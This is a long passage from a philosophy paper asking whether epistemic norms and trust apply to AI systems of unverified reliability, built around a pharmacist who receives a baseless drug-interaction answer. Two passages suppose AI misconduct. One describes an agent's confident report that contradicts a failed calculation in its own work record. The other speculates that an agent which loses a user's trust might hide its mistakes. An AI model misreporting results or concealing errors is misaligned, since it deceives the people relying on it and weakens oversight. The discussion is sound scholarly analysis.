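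A pupil may also have sat the exam and be waiting for the result. *Trust, Distrust, and Epistemic Injustice* (Hawley 2016) describes three ways of lacking trust that fit these three situations. Hawley's neighbour has never offered to write Hawley's book chapter, so Hawley neither trusts nor distrusts her to do it. If the neighbour offered to look after Hawley's garden, either trust or distrust would be right, but Hawley might not know which. If the neighbour regularly promised to turn off her music at midnight and never did, Hawley would distrust her. Hawley's notion of trust is more moral than Kauppinen's, since she takes distrust to include moral criticism, but her distinctions also apply to epistemic trust.

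Hawley concludes that we have two things to get right: whether a situation calls for trust or distrust at all, and, if it does, which one. Someone who does not know how reliable a source is cannot answer the second question. The pharmacist's position is then like Hawley's when her neighbour offers to look after the garden. The argument's conclusion follows only if the pharmacist's position is like Hawley's with regard to the book chapter, where neither trust nor distrust is appropriate, and a missing error rate cannot make it so.

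Kauppinen adds that it is a "grave epistemic injustice" to keep no score for someone without sufficient reason. Similarly, Hawley says that if a friend promised to meet her for coffee and she only estimated the odds of the friend turning up, without being ready to feel let down, she would fail to treat the friend as a mature adult. Whether anyone can wrong an AI system in this way is a separate question. But both remarks imply that we need a reason to keep no score for a source, and that for people, at least, a lack of data is not enough. For example, a hospital that knows nothing about a new pharmacist's accuracy does not conclude that the pharmacist is exempt from epistemic norms.

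### What exempts a source?

Kauppinen thinks agents are exempt because they lack certain capacities, not because others lack evidence about those capacities. In his example, his one-year-old daughter did not understand that hitting her brother was wrong, which would have exempted her regardless of what anyone knew about her understanding.

It is less certain that people keep no score for exempt subjects. *Epistemic Blame isn't Relationship Modification* holds that it is fitting to trust agents like Smartt's four-year-old less, simply because they are unreliable. Heil thinks we should trust the senile mother less even if her condition is severe enough to exempt her. If so, people keep scores for some exempt subjects. Kauppinen could reply that exemption is often partial. Parents may believe a four-year-old who says she has had lunch but not one who says it is nearly midnight. He could add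 that when a subject has no relevant capacities at all, people lower only their reliance on it.

Boult (2016), in *Excusing Prospective Agents*, argues that some children fall between excuse and exemption. Junior, a three-year-old, sees a very convincing fake apple and believes it is real. On the view that one should believe only what is true, he has broken a norm. Boult thinks we cannot treat Junior as exempt, because it would then be hard to understand why adults train him to be a dependable source of information. But Boult also doubts that Junior has a full excuse, which on Clayton Littlejohn's account requires a kind of rational excellence. Boult therefore gives him a "proto-excuse", which reflects the practice of treating children as the epistemic agents they will become. By contrast, Jim, who mistakes every cup of coffee for a bowl of soup after a severe stroke, is exempt.

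Boult's argument depends on Junior's prospects as an agent, so being trained by developers does not by itself put an AI system in Junior's position. Technicians can adjust a blood analyser until its readings improve, and this does not make it a prospective agent of any kind.

To follow the rule against stating as fact something one has no evidence for, the pharmacist's system would have to be able to make claims. It would also have to respond when nothing supported the answer it was about to give, by declining to answer, expressing doubt or consulting an interaction database. Philosophers disagree about whether it would need to do more. *Epistemic Rationality Begins Unreflectively* (Melis and Blakey, 2025) discusses research suggesting that one can form a rational belief without being able to identify and assess the evidence for it. Defenders of the rationality of animals and young children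 use this idea, while reflective accounts of rationality demand more. On the less demanding view, a system might be able to follow the rule without being able to say what its evidence was. Kauppinen does not list the capacities that epistemic norms require, although his daughter's case suggests that some understanding may be among them.

Researchers could test for these capacities without measuring the system's overall reliability. For example, they could remove the document that supports an answer and see whether the system becomes more hesitant. A printed table of drug interactions might have a precisely known error rate but none of these capacities. If *Agency and Architectural Limits* is right about large language models, the pharmacist's system is exempt from epistemic norms because it lacks these capacities too.

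We may also not know whether a system has the relevant capacities. If so, we do not know whether epistemic norms bind it, which is a weaker conclusion than step 5. We normally presume that an adult has these capacities and that a thermometer lacks them, but only because we know what sort of thing each is. The dispute about AI systems is partly about what sort of thing they are.

### Norms that nobody can apply

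A better defense of step 4 by appeal to ignorance starts from the purpose of epistemic norms. On Dogramaci's view, to which Heil is sympathetic, evaluating beliefs helps a community identify reliable informants. If a source were so opaque that nobody could ever tell whether it had complied with a norm, applying the norm to it would not help anybody tell good informants from bad ones, and no violation would ever lead to a loss of trust. One might conclude that a norm does not bind a source when applying it serves no purpose, and that it is not possible to trust such a source in any sense that matters to a community.

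The reply is that a norm can bind someone even if nobody catches them breaking it. Buckley (2022), in *Evidence and Epistemic Normativity*, imagines a club whose members should go to its headquarters every Thursday evening. One member stays at home because he has misleading evidence that it is Wednesday. He has broken the rule, but unknowingly and without blame. Buckley uses the example to answer a different worry, that a rule such as "believe only what is true" cannot guide us because introspection does not reveal which of our beliefs are true. We can investigate whether a belief is true, just as a club member can check a calendar. But the example also supports the reply here, since the man would still have broken the rule if the other members had not noticed his absence.

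This reply works well for a system whose reliability nobody can verify yet. If an epistemic norm binds the system at all, the system broke it when it gave the answer, even though the pharmacist learned only later that the answer had no basis. The defence also confuses a source's reliability with its compliance on a single occasion. Speculative Sam's friends do not know how often he is right about world politics, but they know that he has no evidence this time. Similarly, the pharmacist can find out that one answer was baseless without knowing how often the system's answers are false. An epistemic norm can therefore be of some use even when a source's reliability is unknown.

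The case is less clear for a system that nobody could ever verify. If nobody could ever state its error rate, perhaps because the system and its uses change too quickly, people might still detect particular violations, so the norm would still be useful. If nobody could ever detect a violation either, the defence has some force, though it still seems possible for such a source to break a norm. Suppose the dead historian burned his notes, so that nobody will ever know whether he had evidence for a certain story. If he had none, he broke a norm. A defender could answer that the historian belongs to a class of sources whose faults people often detect, and the imagined system does not. That may be right, but the answer does not apply to the pharmacist's system, whose violation came to light.

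The strength of this defence also depends on whether the norm is objectively correct or only accepted by a group. Ignorance, even permanent ignorance, cannot stop an objectively correct norm from applying. Accepted norms are more vulnerable because they depend on the group's attitudes. Kauppinen says that if nobody in Sweden minded spitting on the floor, there would be no social norm against it there.

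Ignorance can affect which norms people accept, because those who are unsure what AI systems are may not have settled how to respond to a baseless answer. Some may think less of the system as a source, while others report a fault, as they would with a thermometer. The community may then not yet accept any epistemic norm for AI systems, and someone who thinks that accepted norms are the only ones could say that the systems are not yet bound. Buckley, in the same spirit as Goldberg, grounds our acceptance of epistemic norms in the practice of holding one another accountable, so it would be especially important whether people extend that practice to AI systems. But verifying a system's reliability would not settle whether they do. A hospital's staff might hold a system to epistemic norms before anyone had measured its reliability, or might keep treating a thoroughly tested system as an instrument.

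## Can an AI system be trusted, or only relied on?

Suppose the thermometer in a pharmacy's vaccine fridge starts to read three degrees too low. When the pharmacist finds out, they rightly stop relying on it, even though no norm binds a thermometer. So when it becomes appropriate to rely less on something, that alone is not evidence that it has broken a norm, or that any norm applies to it.

The closest published argument to this thermometer objection seems to be Smartt's, which holds that epistemic blame adds nothing to ordinary evaluation. Evaluating a person still differs from evaluating a thermometer, because the pharmacist can tape a warning to a thermometer but cannot sensibly urge it to do better.

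The objection limits what "trust" can mean in the five-step argument. If it meant only reliance, we could trust AI systems as well as thermometers, and step 4 would be false. Trust therefore has to mean reliance plus something more, as Heil and most other philosophers hold. Step 4 would be true if we could not have that further attitude toward any AI system, and several philosophers think we cannot.

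### Trust between people who answer for their work

*We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science* (Koskinen 2023) reaches this conclusion by considering how scientists depend on one another's work. Researchers constantly use results they could not check themselves. A biologist may lack the training to tell whether a statistician's analysis is sound, for example, and peer review helps only if the reviewers are honest and thorough. On a widely accepted view that goes back to John Hardwig's work in the 1980s, science therefore requires trust. This trust is partly moral, because the biologist trusts the statistician not to fake or steal results and to make acceptable judgements about matters such as how much risk of error to run. Such trust makes sense only towards someone who could betray it and can take responsibility for their actions.

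The view allows us to rely on instruments. When we cross a bridge, we trust the engineers and builders, not the bridge. A scientist who does not understand a microscope can still use it responsibly, because someone else understands it and is accountable for it. The same is true of the pharmacist who relies on the fridge thermometer.

Koskinen argues that AI systems break this chain. Paul Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to someone who, by nature, cannot know everything epistemically relevant about it. A microscope is not essentially opaque to someone who doesn't know how it works, because they can learn. Many AI systems are essentially opaque to all human beings, including their developers, so there is nobody the scientist could trust to understand them fully. Koskinen calls such systems epistemic quasi-agents. They have a role that only colleagues used to have, but they cannot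 take responsibility for their work.

One of Koskinen's examples comes from Tom Brown and colleagues, who designed a small printed patch that makes image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster. It is not entirely clear why the patch works. A scientist would probably notice if a classifier labelled a seagull a toaster, but could easily miss a less absurd mistake that was just as serious. The pharmacist has this problem too, because an incorrect answer of "safe" looks the same as a correct one.

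If Koskinen is right, the pharmacist's system would remain an unsuitable object of trust even after someone had verified its reliability. Juan Durán and Nico Formanek hold that scientists may rely on an opaque computer process if they can show, by validating its results and examining its record, that it is consistently reliable. Koskinen accepts that this describes how scientists work with AI, but replies that it justifies only reliance, not trust. Her argument supports step 4 but, like Pepijn Al's, makes the words "of unverified reliability" unnecessary.

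People can perhaps answer for a thing without fully understanding it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Similarly, an AI developer could answer for having tested a system properly and for warning users about untested conditions. But this would make it appropriate to trust the developer, not the system. The developer of the pharmacist's system cannot give even that assurance, because it does not know how often the system errs.

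One objection is that we trust our colleagues even though their minds are opaque too. Koskinen replies that in science the justification for a claim is public and does not depend on how anybody thought of it, whereas a classifier's output may have no independent justification. This reply is weaker when an AI system returns a proof that others can check or a list of studies they can read. Koskinen agrees with Eamon Duede that opacity is harmless when scientists use AI only to find hypotheses and then justify them by other means. The pharmacist received only the claim that the drugs were safe together, with no such justification.

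### Responding to trust

Drawing on work by Karen Jones and Thomas Simpson, Pepijn Al holds that trust helps people cope with the vulnerability of depending on others. It can do so only if those we trust can respond to our trust. Animals and institutions may be able to, so perhaps we can trust them, but narrow AI systems cannot. Al concludes that we should direct our trust to those who can respond to it and whom we can hold responsible.

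For Jones, a trustworthy person treats someone's counting on them to do something as a reason to do it. An AI system might show something similar. The pharmacist could tell it that its answer will go straight to the ward unchecked, and it might then consult an interaction database that it would otherwise have ignored. That would distinguish it from a thermometer, which is no more accurate when the vaccines are expensive. Al could reply that the system was responding to the words and not to the trust. A single test would not settle this, but Al's reply would be less convincing if the system took more care in many different situations where people were counting on it, however they described them.

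It is also unclear whether epistemic trust requires this kind of response. If a brilliant toxicologist did not care whether anyone relied on her, her colleagues might not count on her to answer an urgent call, but they could still adopt her beliefs about poisons. Kauppinen says that epistemic trust, unlike practical trust, involves no assumption of good will or commitment to moral norms. Al's argument may show that we cannot depend on AI systems as we depend on friends, but that would leave open whether we can trust their judgement.

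### Does the case against trust go in a circle?

Koskinen makes accountability a condition of trust. Kauppinen explains epistemic accountability as liability to lose trust. Together, these views imply that we can trust a source only if we can hold it to account, and that we can hold it to account epistemically only if we could trust it. A human colleague meets both conditions and a thermometer meets neither. In a disputed case, we would need to know whether the source met one condition before we could tell whether it met the other.

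Anyone who defends step 4 by saying that we cannot hold AI systems to account for what they assert is assuming what step 5 is supposed to prove. If we cannot hold them to account, then by definition no epistemic norm binds them.

Koskinen can avoid the circle because the accountability she has in mind is largely moral. It is the ability to take responsibility for one's choices, and we could presumably find out whether an AI system has this ability without first deciding whether epistemic norms bind it. But step 4 would then need the further premise that only morally responsible agents can be objects of epistemic trust, which looks doubtful. Some philosophers think that psychopaths are exempt from moral blame because they cannot grasp moral reasons, yet a psychopathic chemist who kept making baseless claims about chemistry would surely deserve less trust on the subject.

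### Obligations that come from functions

In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) argue that philosophers have modelled trustworthiness too closely on human psychology. We can judge whether a self-driving car is trustworthy without knowing whether it has good will or a virtuous character. Simion and Kelp propose that being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations, and that an AI system's obligations come from its functions.

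An artefact can have two sorts of function. Its design function is whatever its designers meant it to do. It may also have an etiological function, which comes from its history. A knife has the function of cutting because cutting benefited people, and that benefit helps to explain why people still make knives. The two functions can conflict. Suppose somebody designs a cancer-detection system so that it cannot recognise the simplest tumours. It works as designed, but it fails to do what it ought to do, because people keep making cancer-detection systems on account of earlier ones having detected tumours. Simion and Kelp hold that the obligation from history overrides the one from design in such conflicts.

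This account would give the pharmacist grounds for complaint. If drug-interaction systems persist because earlier ones gave correct warnings, then the pharmacist's system ought to give correct warnings, even if its designers wanted only fluent answers. Simion and Kelp apply the same idea to human speech. They think the practice of telling people things has survived because it spread knowledge, and that it malfunctions when speakers lack knowledge. The account therefore yields a standard much like the rule against baseless assertion.

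That standard may not be a norm in Kauppinen's sense, however. Simion and Kelp introduce functions with the example of the heart, which malfunctions if it does not beat at a normal rate. Kauppinen uses the same example to object to the philosopher Tyler Burge's talk of "natural norms" that come from functions. Kauppinen finds the term misleading because we can say that a heart should beat efficiently without holding it responsible for doing so. On this view, functions yield only evaluative standards.

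Dong-yong Choi raises a related objection, that merely having a function does not oblige an AI system to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion (2024), in *Trustworthy AI*, reply that functional items ought to fulfil their functions only when they are working normally in normal conditions. A satellite navigation device that nobody ever installs violates no obligation. This reply makes such obligations more plausible, but it does not show that anybody could hold a device to account for violating them. One can accept Kelp and Simion's account of functions and still conclude that no norm binds the pharmacist's system.

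The same problem affects Kelp and Simion's treatment of betrayal. Fei Song objects that their account implies, implausibly, that AI systems can betray us. Kelp and Simion are willing to accept that implication. On their view, betrayal is the breach of a normative expectation. They borrow an example from Hawley, in which a colleague who always brings extra sandwiches to work one day brings none. He does not betray you, because you only predicted that he would bring them. But they think functions give rise to norms for AI systems, so these systems could betray us.

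Kelp and Simion add that people ordinarily say they trust their own well-maintained car and distrust a neighbour's old wreck. Anyone who denies that artefacts can be trusted has to explain why so many people are mistaken. This is a fair challenge, but people talk about thermometers in the same way. If a faulty thermometer can betray the pharmacist, betrayal no longer distinguishes trust from reliance, and the thermometer objection applies again.

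Song's own proposal in *Network of AI and trustworthy* (2023) is to trust a whole network of people and technology, which deserves trust if its people are trustworthy and its technology is reliable. Kelp and Simion answer that a network can treat some groups unjustly even if every person in it has good will and every machine is reliable. A simpler limitation for the present argument is that, if the pharmacist can trust only the network, any epistemic norm the network breaks binds the network rather than the AI system, which is merely one of its parts.

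### Functions that work against the user

J. Adam Carter accepts that functions can generate obligations but doubts that Simion and Kelp's account suits most AI systems. In *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI* (2023), he distinguishes systems whose function is to represent the world accurately, such as tumour detectors, from systems with practical functions, such as YouTube's recommender, which serves to keep people watching. If practical functions count, a recommender that spreads conspiracy theories is perfectly trustworthy as long as viewers stay. Counting only representational functions avoids that result, but then AlphaCode, a useful program-writing system from DeepMind, doesn't qualify as trustworthy either. Carter therefore worries that the account would class too many systems as untrustworthy.

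Carter also put ChatGPT among the systems without a representational function, reasoning that its developers optimised it for fluent conversation and not for accuracy. If so, the obligation to give correct answers might bind a specialised drug-interaction checker but not the general chatbot that many clinicians use. But functions that come from history can change. If people now keep using chatbots partly because the answers are often right, giving right answers may have become one of the chatbots' functions. The pharmacist would therefore need to know why people use the system as well as what its developers optimised it for.

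Kelp and Simion reply that an AI system is primarily trustworthy *to do* something. The recommender may be entirely trustworthy to keep people watching. That seems correct, but a system can then be trustworthy in their sense and still be a terrible source of information. The pharmacist needs a system that is trustworthy in what it says about drugs.

According to Kelp and Simion, Rune Nyrup shares Carter's worry about recommenders and offers an alternative account. Simion and Kelp favour examples of tools such as knives, whose functions usually serve their users. Other artefacts reliably serve interests opposed to their users'. A recommender may hold viewers' attention by feeding an addiction, and a credit-scoring system may serve a lender well even though it is much less accurate for a small minority of applicants. Such systems function properly but do not deserve the trust of the people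 they affect.

The alternative, *modest anthropocentrism*, treats an AI system as a participant in a social practice. The system's obligations come from the norms that should govern its role, given any changes its presence makes to the practice. For example, a diagnostic system that cannot explain its diagnoses may be acceptable while doctors still understand their patients' conditions well enough to give the explanations themselves. If doctors leave so much to the system that they lose this understanding, the system acquires an obligation to explain. The view is anthropocentric because it derives obligations from human roles, and modest because it does not require AI systems to be conscious or morally responsible.

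This account fits the pharmacist's case better than an appeal to functions does. The system filled a role that usually belongs to a knowledgeable colleague, who should not call a drug combination safe without any basis. If the hospital had arranged for someone to check every answer against a database, the system's role would be closer to that of a colleague who offers first guesses, and a less demanding rule might apply. But a rule for a role does not necessarily make whatever fills that role accountable. A hospital may require a fridge alarm to sound within a minute, but if the alarm is late, the hospital holds the engineers or the manufacturer accountable.

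### Trust as an unquestioning attitude

C. Thi Nguyen gives a different reason for thinking that objects can be trusted, which is that one form of trust is an unquestioning attitude. A climber trusts a rope when she stops asking herself whether it will hold and concentrates on the rock. This kind of trust doesn't require the rope to have a mind, but it goes further than reliance, since a climber can rely on a rope while worrying about it all the way up.

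*Caveat Usor* applies this idea to AI. It argues that trust is a cluster of related attitudes, some of which require the trusted party to have feelings or a moral standing that current AI systems lack. But someone who no longer questions what a system tells them about a subject trusts it in Nguyen's sense. Such trust should come with vigilance, meaning a readiness to start questioning again when there are signs that something is wrong, but it is incompatible with actively searching for those signs. A pharmacist who checks every answer therefore does not trust the system, while one who checks only when an answer seems odd does.

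Koskinen does not dispute that people can have such attitudes, but she thinks the only question that matters in science is when a responsible scientist may rely on an instrument. A scientist should not stop questioning an instrument without good reason. Step 4, however, depends on whether people can have the attitude at all. If climbers can trust ropes, a pharmacist can trust an AI system of unknown reliability, although doing so may be foolish.

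Nguyen's notion of trust makes step 4 false, but it does not bring the system under any norm. A climber who sees that her rope has frayed withdraws her trust and starts to question the rope again, but the rope has broken no rule. Step 3 would still limit epistemic norms to possible objects of trust, but these would now include nearly everything that people use.

### Which kind of trust does the argument need?

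The argument needs a kind of trust whose loss can be a way of holding a source to account. Nguyen's concept of trust requires too little, because we can lose that trust in a frayed rope without holding the rope to account. Koskinen's is too demanding, because it includes confidence that colleagues will not steal or lie, and a source can break an epistemic norm without doing either. *What kind of trust does AI deserve, if any?* comes closer. It holds that AI could merit only epistemic trust, which it defines as trust in something purely as a provider of information, but it leaves open whether AI can be trusted in this way. The definition also seems to fit a thermometer, which only provides information.

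Kauppinen's epistemic trust lies between reliance and trust that requires good will. AI systems' lack of good will therefore doesn't make them unsuitable objects of it. But epistemic trust includes joint inquiry and confidence as well as belief, so it involves more than relying on an instrument such as a thermometer, which cannot take part in joint inquiry.

Among current AI systems, research agents are probably the best candidates for such trust. Given a question, such an agent can plan a search, read papers, write and run programs, and report what it found. Suppose the pharmacist asks one to spend the afternoon finding out whether two drugs are safe together for patients with kidney disease. Nobody has established how often its reports on such questions are right.

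### Believing what the agent says

The pharmacist might well believe a claim just because it appears in the agent's report, but people also believe that a fridge is at four degrees because the thermometer reads four. Kauppinen's epistemic trust is a response to what a source believes or asserts, so the agent would differ from the thermometer only if it had beliefs or made assertions. Philosophers disagree about whether it does.

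An agent's behaviour gives us more evidence about whether it has beliefs than a chatbot's single answer does. Suppose the agent finds a study of patients with poor kidney function, changes the dose in its later calculations, and searches for similar studies. The study's finding guides what the agent does next, much as a belief would. Kauppinen points out that we can attribute beliefs to people based on their behaviour and adopt those beliefs ourselves, without being told anything. The pharmacist could likewise adopt a dose from the agent's calculations even if the dose never appeared in its report.

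An agent's report may also conflict with the record of its work, as when the record shows that a calculation failed but the report presents a confident result. In a human colleague, that would suggest dishonesty, which threatens practical trust but may leave epistemic trust intact. In an agent, the mismatch by itself is weak evidence of a view that differs from what the agent says, because a thermometer with a working sensor and a broken display shows a similar mismatch and has no views. The way information guides the agent's later work is better evidence.

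### Inquiring together

This is the clearest difference between a research agent and a thermometer. The pharmacist can divide the work with the agent, object that a study included only young patients, and ask it to look again. The agent can raise a difficulty the pharmacist overlooked. The pharmacist can also become less willing to work with it in this way but still use it for other tasks. After a careless review, they might still ask it to find particular papers but no longer let it decide which ones matter.

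In discussing the oncologist Matilda, Kauppinen allows that someone who makes claims they cannot back up may not be a fully reliable partner in inquiry. Research agents can usually offer reasons when asked. Critics may say that these reasons are reconstructions, and Koskinen warns that an explanation produced after the fact may not accurately show how an opaque system reached its result. But Koskinen also says that a scientific justification need not resemble the thinking that led to a claim. If the agent's reasons are good and the pharmacist can check them, their origin does not seem to prevent the two from inquiring together.

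Value judgements are more of an obstacle. When reviewing the evidence, the agent has to decide how much is enough and whether missing a dangerous combination would be worse than a false alarm. Koskinen would say that the pharmacist can trust a human partner to make these choices acceptably because the partner can take responsibility for them. The pharmacist could state beforehand how cautious the review should be, but could not foresee every such choice. If partners must take responsibility for such choices, the agent is at most a very versatile instrument, but some research agents already qualify as partners if it is enough to be able to contribute evidence, respond to objections and correct mistakes.

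Kauppinen does not say which of these is necessary for partnership. He separates epistemic trust from judgements of character, which favours the less demanding view. So does his example of the extremely cautious believer, who makes a poor partner because of how he handles evidence, whatever his moral character. On that view, step 4 is false as a general claim about AI systems of unverified reliability, at least for this part of trust. A simpler system that gave one answer and could not respond to an objection would still fail the test.

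### Feeling let down

Some people clearly feel let down by AI systems, or at least have attitudes that prepare them for it. In *A phenomenology and epistemology of large language models*, Heersmink, de Rooij and colleagues argued that users can experience the chatbots of 2023 as "quasi-others", a category between mere objects and living creatures. The chatbots wrote in the first person, answered follow-up questions and appeared to understand what they were told. In March 2023, ChatGPT told one of the philosophers that the *Mona Lisa* was painted in 1802, about three centuries too late. A user who thought of the chatbot as someone who knew about art might have felt let down, not merely inconvenienced.

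Heersmink and colleagues think that such experiences can lead to unwarranted trust. The experiences don't show that the feeling is fitting, since people also get angry at printers. On Kelp and Simion's account, feeling let down differs from mere disappointment because it involves an expectation that we were entitled to hold the other party to. The pharmacist can fittingly feel let down by the research agent only if the agent was answerable for doing better.

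The same circularity therefore arises in this part of Kauppinen's account. We cannot tell whether feeling let down is fitting without already knowing whether an epistemic norm binds the agent, so we cannot use the feeling's fittingness to find out whether one does. This part of the account supports step 4 no more than it supports the denial of step 4.

A defender of step 4 might argue that anything that can be trusted must be a fitting object of all three attitudes. The longer version of Kauppinen's definition gives this some support, since it describes holding a source to account as reducing belief, partnership and confidence together. But he calls the definition tentative, and his example of the cautious believer shows that the three attitudes need not occur together. Similarly, a research agent might be a possible partner in inquiry before anyone had settled whether it could let us down.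 To settle that, we would have to ask whether showing the agent that it had lost our trust could hold it to account, or would only be another way of adjusting an instrument.

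## Can losing trust be a sanction for an AI system?

When Speculative Sam's friends stop believing him about world politics, he loses something he wants. Kauppinen's account depends on this loss, because losing credibility can hold people accountable only if it gives them a reason to take more care. If the pharmacist tells an AI system that they no longer trust it on drug interactions, the system will probably apologise and may consult a database before answering again. But it isn't clear that the system has lost anything, and if it hasn't, the pharmacist may only have adjusted its behaviour rather than held it accountable.

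### Why Butlin and Viebahn say no

In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) argue that an entity can make assertions only if its outputs have the function of describing how things are and those who deal with it can sanction it. They include the second condition because they regard assertion as a social practice governed by norms.

A newly pretrained language model, which has learned only to predict the next word of a text, does not meet the requirement about function, because it serves to produce likely text, including popular mistakes. Developers then fine-tune the model, partly by rewarding correct answers or "groundedness", which roughly means having support from a source. Once a model answers as it does partly because correct answers were rewarded, its outputs may have acquired the function of informing people. Butlin and Viebahn therefore accept that some fine-tuned models may produce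 descriptions in the required sense.

Butlin and Viebahn think these models still fail the requirement about sanctions. To sanction a speaker, listeners must track the speaker's credibility, the speaker must be sensitive to it, and losing it must be bad for the speaker. *Chatting with Bots* reports that Butlin and Viebahn agree we can track how often a chatbot is right. They also allow that human ratings during fine-tuning may make some chatbots sensitive to their credibility. But they do not think losing credibility is bad for a chatbot. In a passage quoted in Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, they write that such systems "do not have interests of their own". To have interests, a system would probably have to be conscious or care about some properties of itself or its environment.

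Butlin and Viebahn explain why harm matters for sanctions by describing a thermometer with a button for reporting inaccurate readings. After enough presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. People keep track of its credibility and it responds to their reports, but it seems implausible that they are sanctioning it.

Kauppinen has to exclude this thermometer as well. His broad notion of a sanction requires the violator to notice the response, but one might say that a thermometer notices button presses if it counts them. He could reply that noticing the response requires understanding it as a criticism. A research agent might pass that test. If the pharmacist objected that a study covered only young patients, the agent might look for the same flaw in the other studies it had used.

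But the pharmacist has then given the agent both information about a mistake and a sign that they trust it less. If the agent would have made the same changes after hearing about the mistake from someone who still trusted it, the lost trust made no difference. Sam, however, may shrug when his friends say he has no evidence, but he minds when they stop listening. For lost trust to sanction an AI system, the loss itself must influence the system, in addition to anything the system learns about its error. Butlin and Viebahn's condition about harm explains how that could happen, since a speaker has a reason to avoid losing credibility if the loss is bad for them.

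### Agents that remember

The journal *Ergo* accepted *AI assertion* in April 2024. Since then, people have begun to use agents that work on long tasks and keep notes from one session to the next. Suppose the pharmacist's research agent is one of these, and the pharmacist tells it that it may no longer choose which papers matter. The agent makes a note of this, and a week later it reads the note and asks the pharmacist to approve the papers it has selected.

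This agent is sensitive to its credibility with a particular person, whereas the earlier chatbots were sensitive mainly to their training ratings. But memory alone does not make losing credibility bad for the agent. The thermometer with the button also needs memory to count the presses, and losing credibility is not bad for it.

Long-term goals may matter more. Suppose the hospital has instructed the agent to get every ward to adopt safer doses by the end of the year. If the staff stop believing its reports, it will fail. Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, say that something is harmful only if it causes bad experiences, frustrates a desire, sets back an interest or lowers an agent's quality of life. They are sympathetic to the idea that AI systems can have desires, but they do not see why blame should generally frustrate those desires. But losing credibility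 plausibly would frustrate the desires of an agent that needed people to believe it.

Butlin and Viebahn give no theory of interests, so it is hard to say whether such an agent cares about anything in their sense. If caring only requires representing a goal and working steadily towards it, some agents already care, and losing credibility can be bad for them. But the hospital could remove the agent's need to be believed by deleting one line of its instructions, while a person's interest in being believed is much harder to remove. Agents with memory and long-term goals therefore give some reason to doubt Butlin and Viebahn's verdict, but not clearly enough to reverse it.

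Researchers could test whether losing trust has an effect of its own by correcting an agent's mistakes in identical words, sometimes adding that the user trusts it as much as before and sometimes that the user now trusts it less. If the agent took more care only when told it had lost trust, the loss would have an effect beyond that of the correction. However, an agent that needs people to believe it could also protect its standing by hiding its mistakes, as people do. If showing distrust mostly led the agent to hide mistakes, it would not make the agent more likely to conform to epistemic norms, so it would not be a sanction in Kauppinen's sense.

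### Do chatbots assert anything?

If Butlin and Viebahn are right, the pharmacist's system asserted nothing when it said the drugs were safe together. In *Chatting with Bots*, Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne give three reasons to take the opposite view seriously. First, people keep using chatbots partly because the outputs are often informative. Second, chatbots seem to switch between stating, asking, quoting and pretending, and a falsehood in a factual answer worries us more than one in a story. Third, chatbots often behave like people making assertions: they defend and explain their claims, and retract them when a user shows that the claims lack support.

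Williams and Bayne also set out four objections. Chatbots may not understand what they say and may lack beliefs and intentions. They may be unable to reason about what their listeners think, which Paul Grice's theory of meaning requires of speakers. And the norms of assertion may not apply to them, as Butlin and Viebahn argue. Williams and Bayne reply that chatbots probably have many of the missing features in part. For example, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found patterns in the internal activity of two LLaMA models that tracked whether a statement was true. By shifting this activity, they made the models treat false statements as true and true ones as false. These states have at least something in common with beliefs.

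Williams and Bayne conclude that chatbots are "proto-asserters", like a toddler who answers "zoo!" when asked what she did today. They point out that losing credibility isn't bad for a toddler in any robust sense either, although she can learn when a carer tells her that the animal in a picture is a rhinoceros, not a dinosaur. The comparison is a good reason to think that assertion comes in degrees, but a weaker reason to think that correcting a chatbot sanctions it, because the thermometer with the button also responds to correction. Williams and Bayne answer that the thermometer cannot defend its readings or switch to telling stories. Those differences make it less like a speaker, but they don't explain why correcting something more like a speaker would be a sanction.

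Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, denies that present-day language models can assert. On this view, assertion requires the ability to cooperate, and a cooperative speaker has "discursive respect" for listeners, which means taking account of what they want to find out and acting accordingly. This respect must be mutual, because anyone who benefits from it without returning it is taking advantage. So if language models respected us, we would owe them respect in return. Almotahari holds that we owe them none, and concludes that they do not respect us. They might still pass on knowledge without telling us anything, as a reliable clock does.

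The argument will not persuade anyone who is unsure what we owe AI systems. But if these systems have no regard for their listeners, that would help explain why losing credibility doesn't matter to them. A speaker who never cared about getting things right for the pharmacist has little reason to care about losing the pharmacist's trust.

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, argues that talking to a chatbot is make-believe in which we treat it as a fictional character who can assert things. The pharmacist's reproach would then be part of the make-believe and would sanction nobody. Williams and Bayne object that Mallory sees no deep difference between a chatbot and a calculator, except that the chatbot is a better prop. A fictionalist can also accept that the pharmacist has a real complaint, as long as it is against someone outside the make-believe.

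### Could the company answer for the system?

That someone might be the developer or the hospital, if the system was speaking on its behalf. Philip Nickel proposed this idea, called proxy assertion, in 2013. He compared such machines to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to a shop for flour. She says the words, but her father is responsible for them. Green and Michel apply the idea to a police department whose AI system issues traffic fines. The department implicitly endorses each fine, so people who lose trust in the system also lose trust in the department, which has a reputation to protect.

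The idea fits the pharmacist's case less well. The father knew what he wanted his daughter to ask for, but nobody at the company decided that these two drugs were safe together. Butlin and Viebahn raise a further problem, which Williams and Bayne endorse. When a proxy reads out another person's words, only that other person asserts anything. But a proxy who speaks freely for someone makes their own claims about what that person believes, and listeners can sanction the proxy for getting it wrong. A general chatbot does not read from a script, and if it speaks freely, the question of whether anyone can sanction it remains.

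Löhr argues that a company is responsible for some of what its chatbot says, but not all of it. Suppose Amazon sells a home assistant that keeps learning from its owner. If the owner asks for chocolate and receives socks, Amazon owes an apology. If the assistant says the sun is shining when it isn't, Amazon owes no apology, because nobody there controlled or could have predicted the remark. If such mistakes continued for months, Amazon would be liable for a defective product, but still not for each false statement.

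An assertion normally makes the speaker answerable to the particular person who heard it. Löhr calls it a "speech act responsibility gap" when no one is answerable. We must either extend our notion of responsibility to some chatbots, as Löhr prefers, or conclude that they do not really speak.

Unpredictability seems a weak excuse for a company. A restaurant that never checks its fridges cannot foresee which customer will fall ill, but it owes an apology to each one who does. The developer that released the pharmacist's system without knowing its error rate is in a similar position. Löhr could reply that the restaurant apologises for its food, and that the developer would likewise be apologising for its product, not for telling the pharmacist anything. That seems right, because although the pharmacist may now trust the developer's testing less, the developer never expressed an opinion about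 these two drugs.

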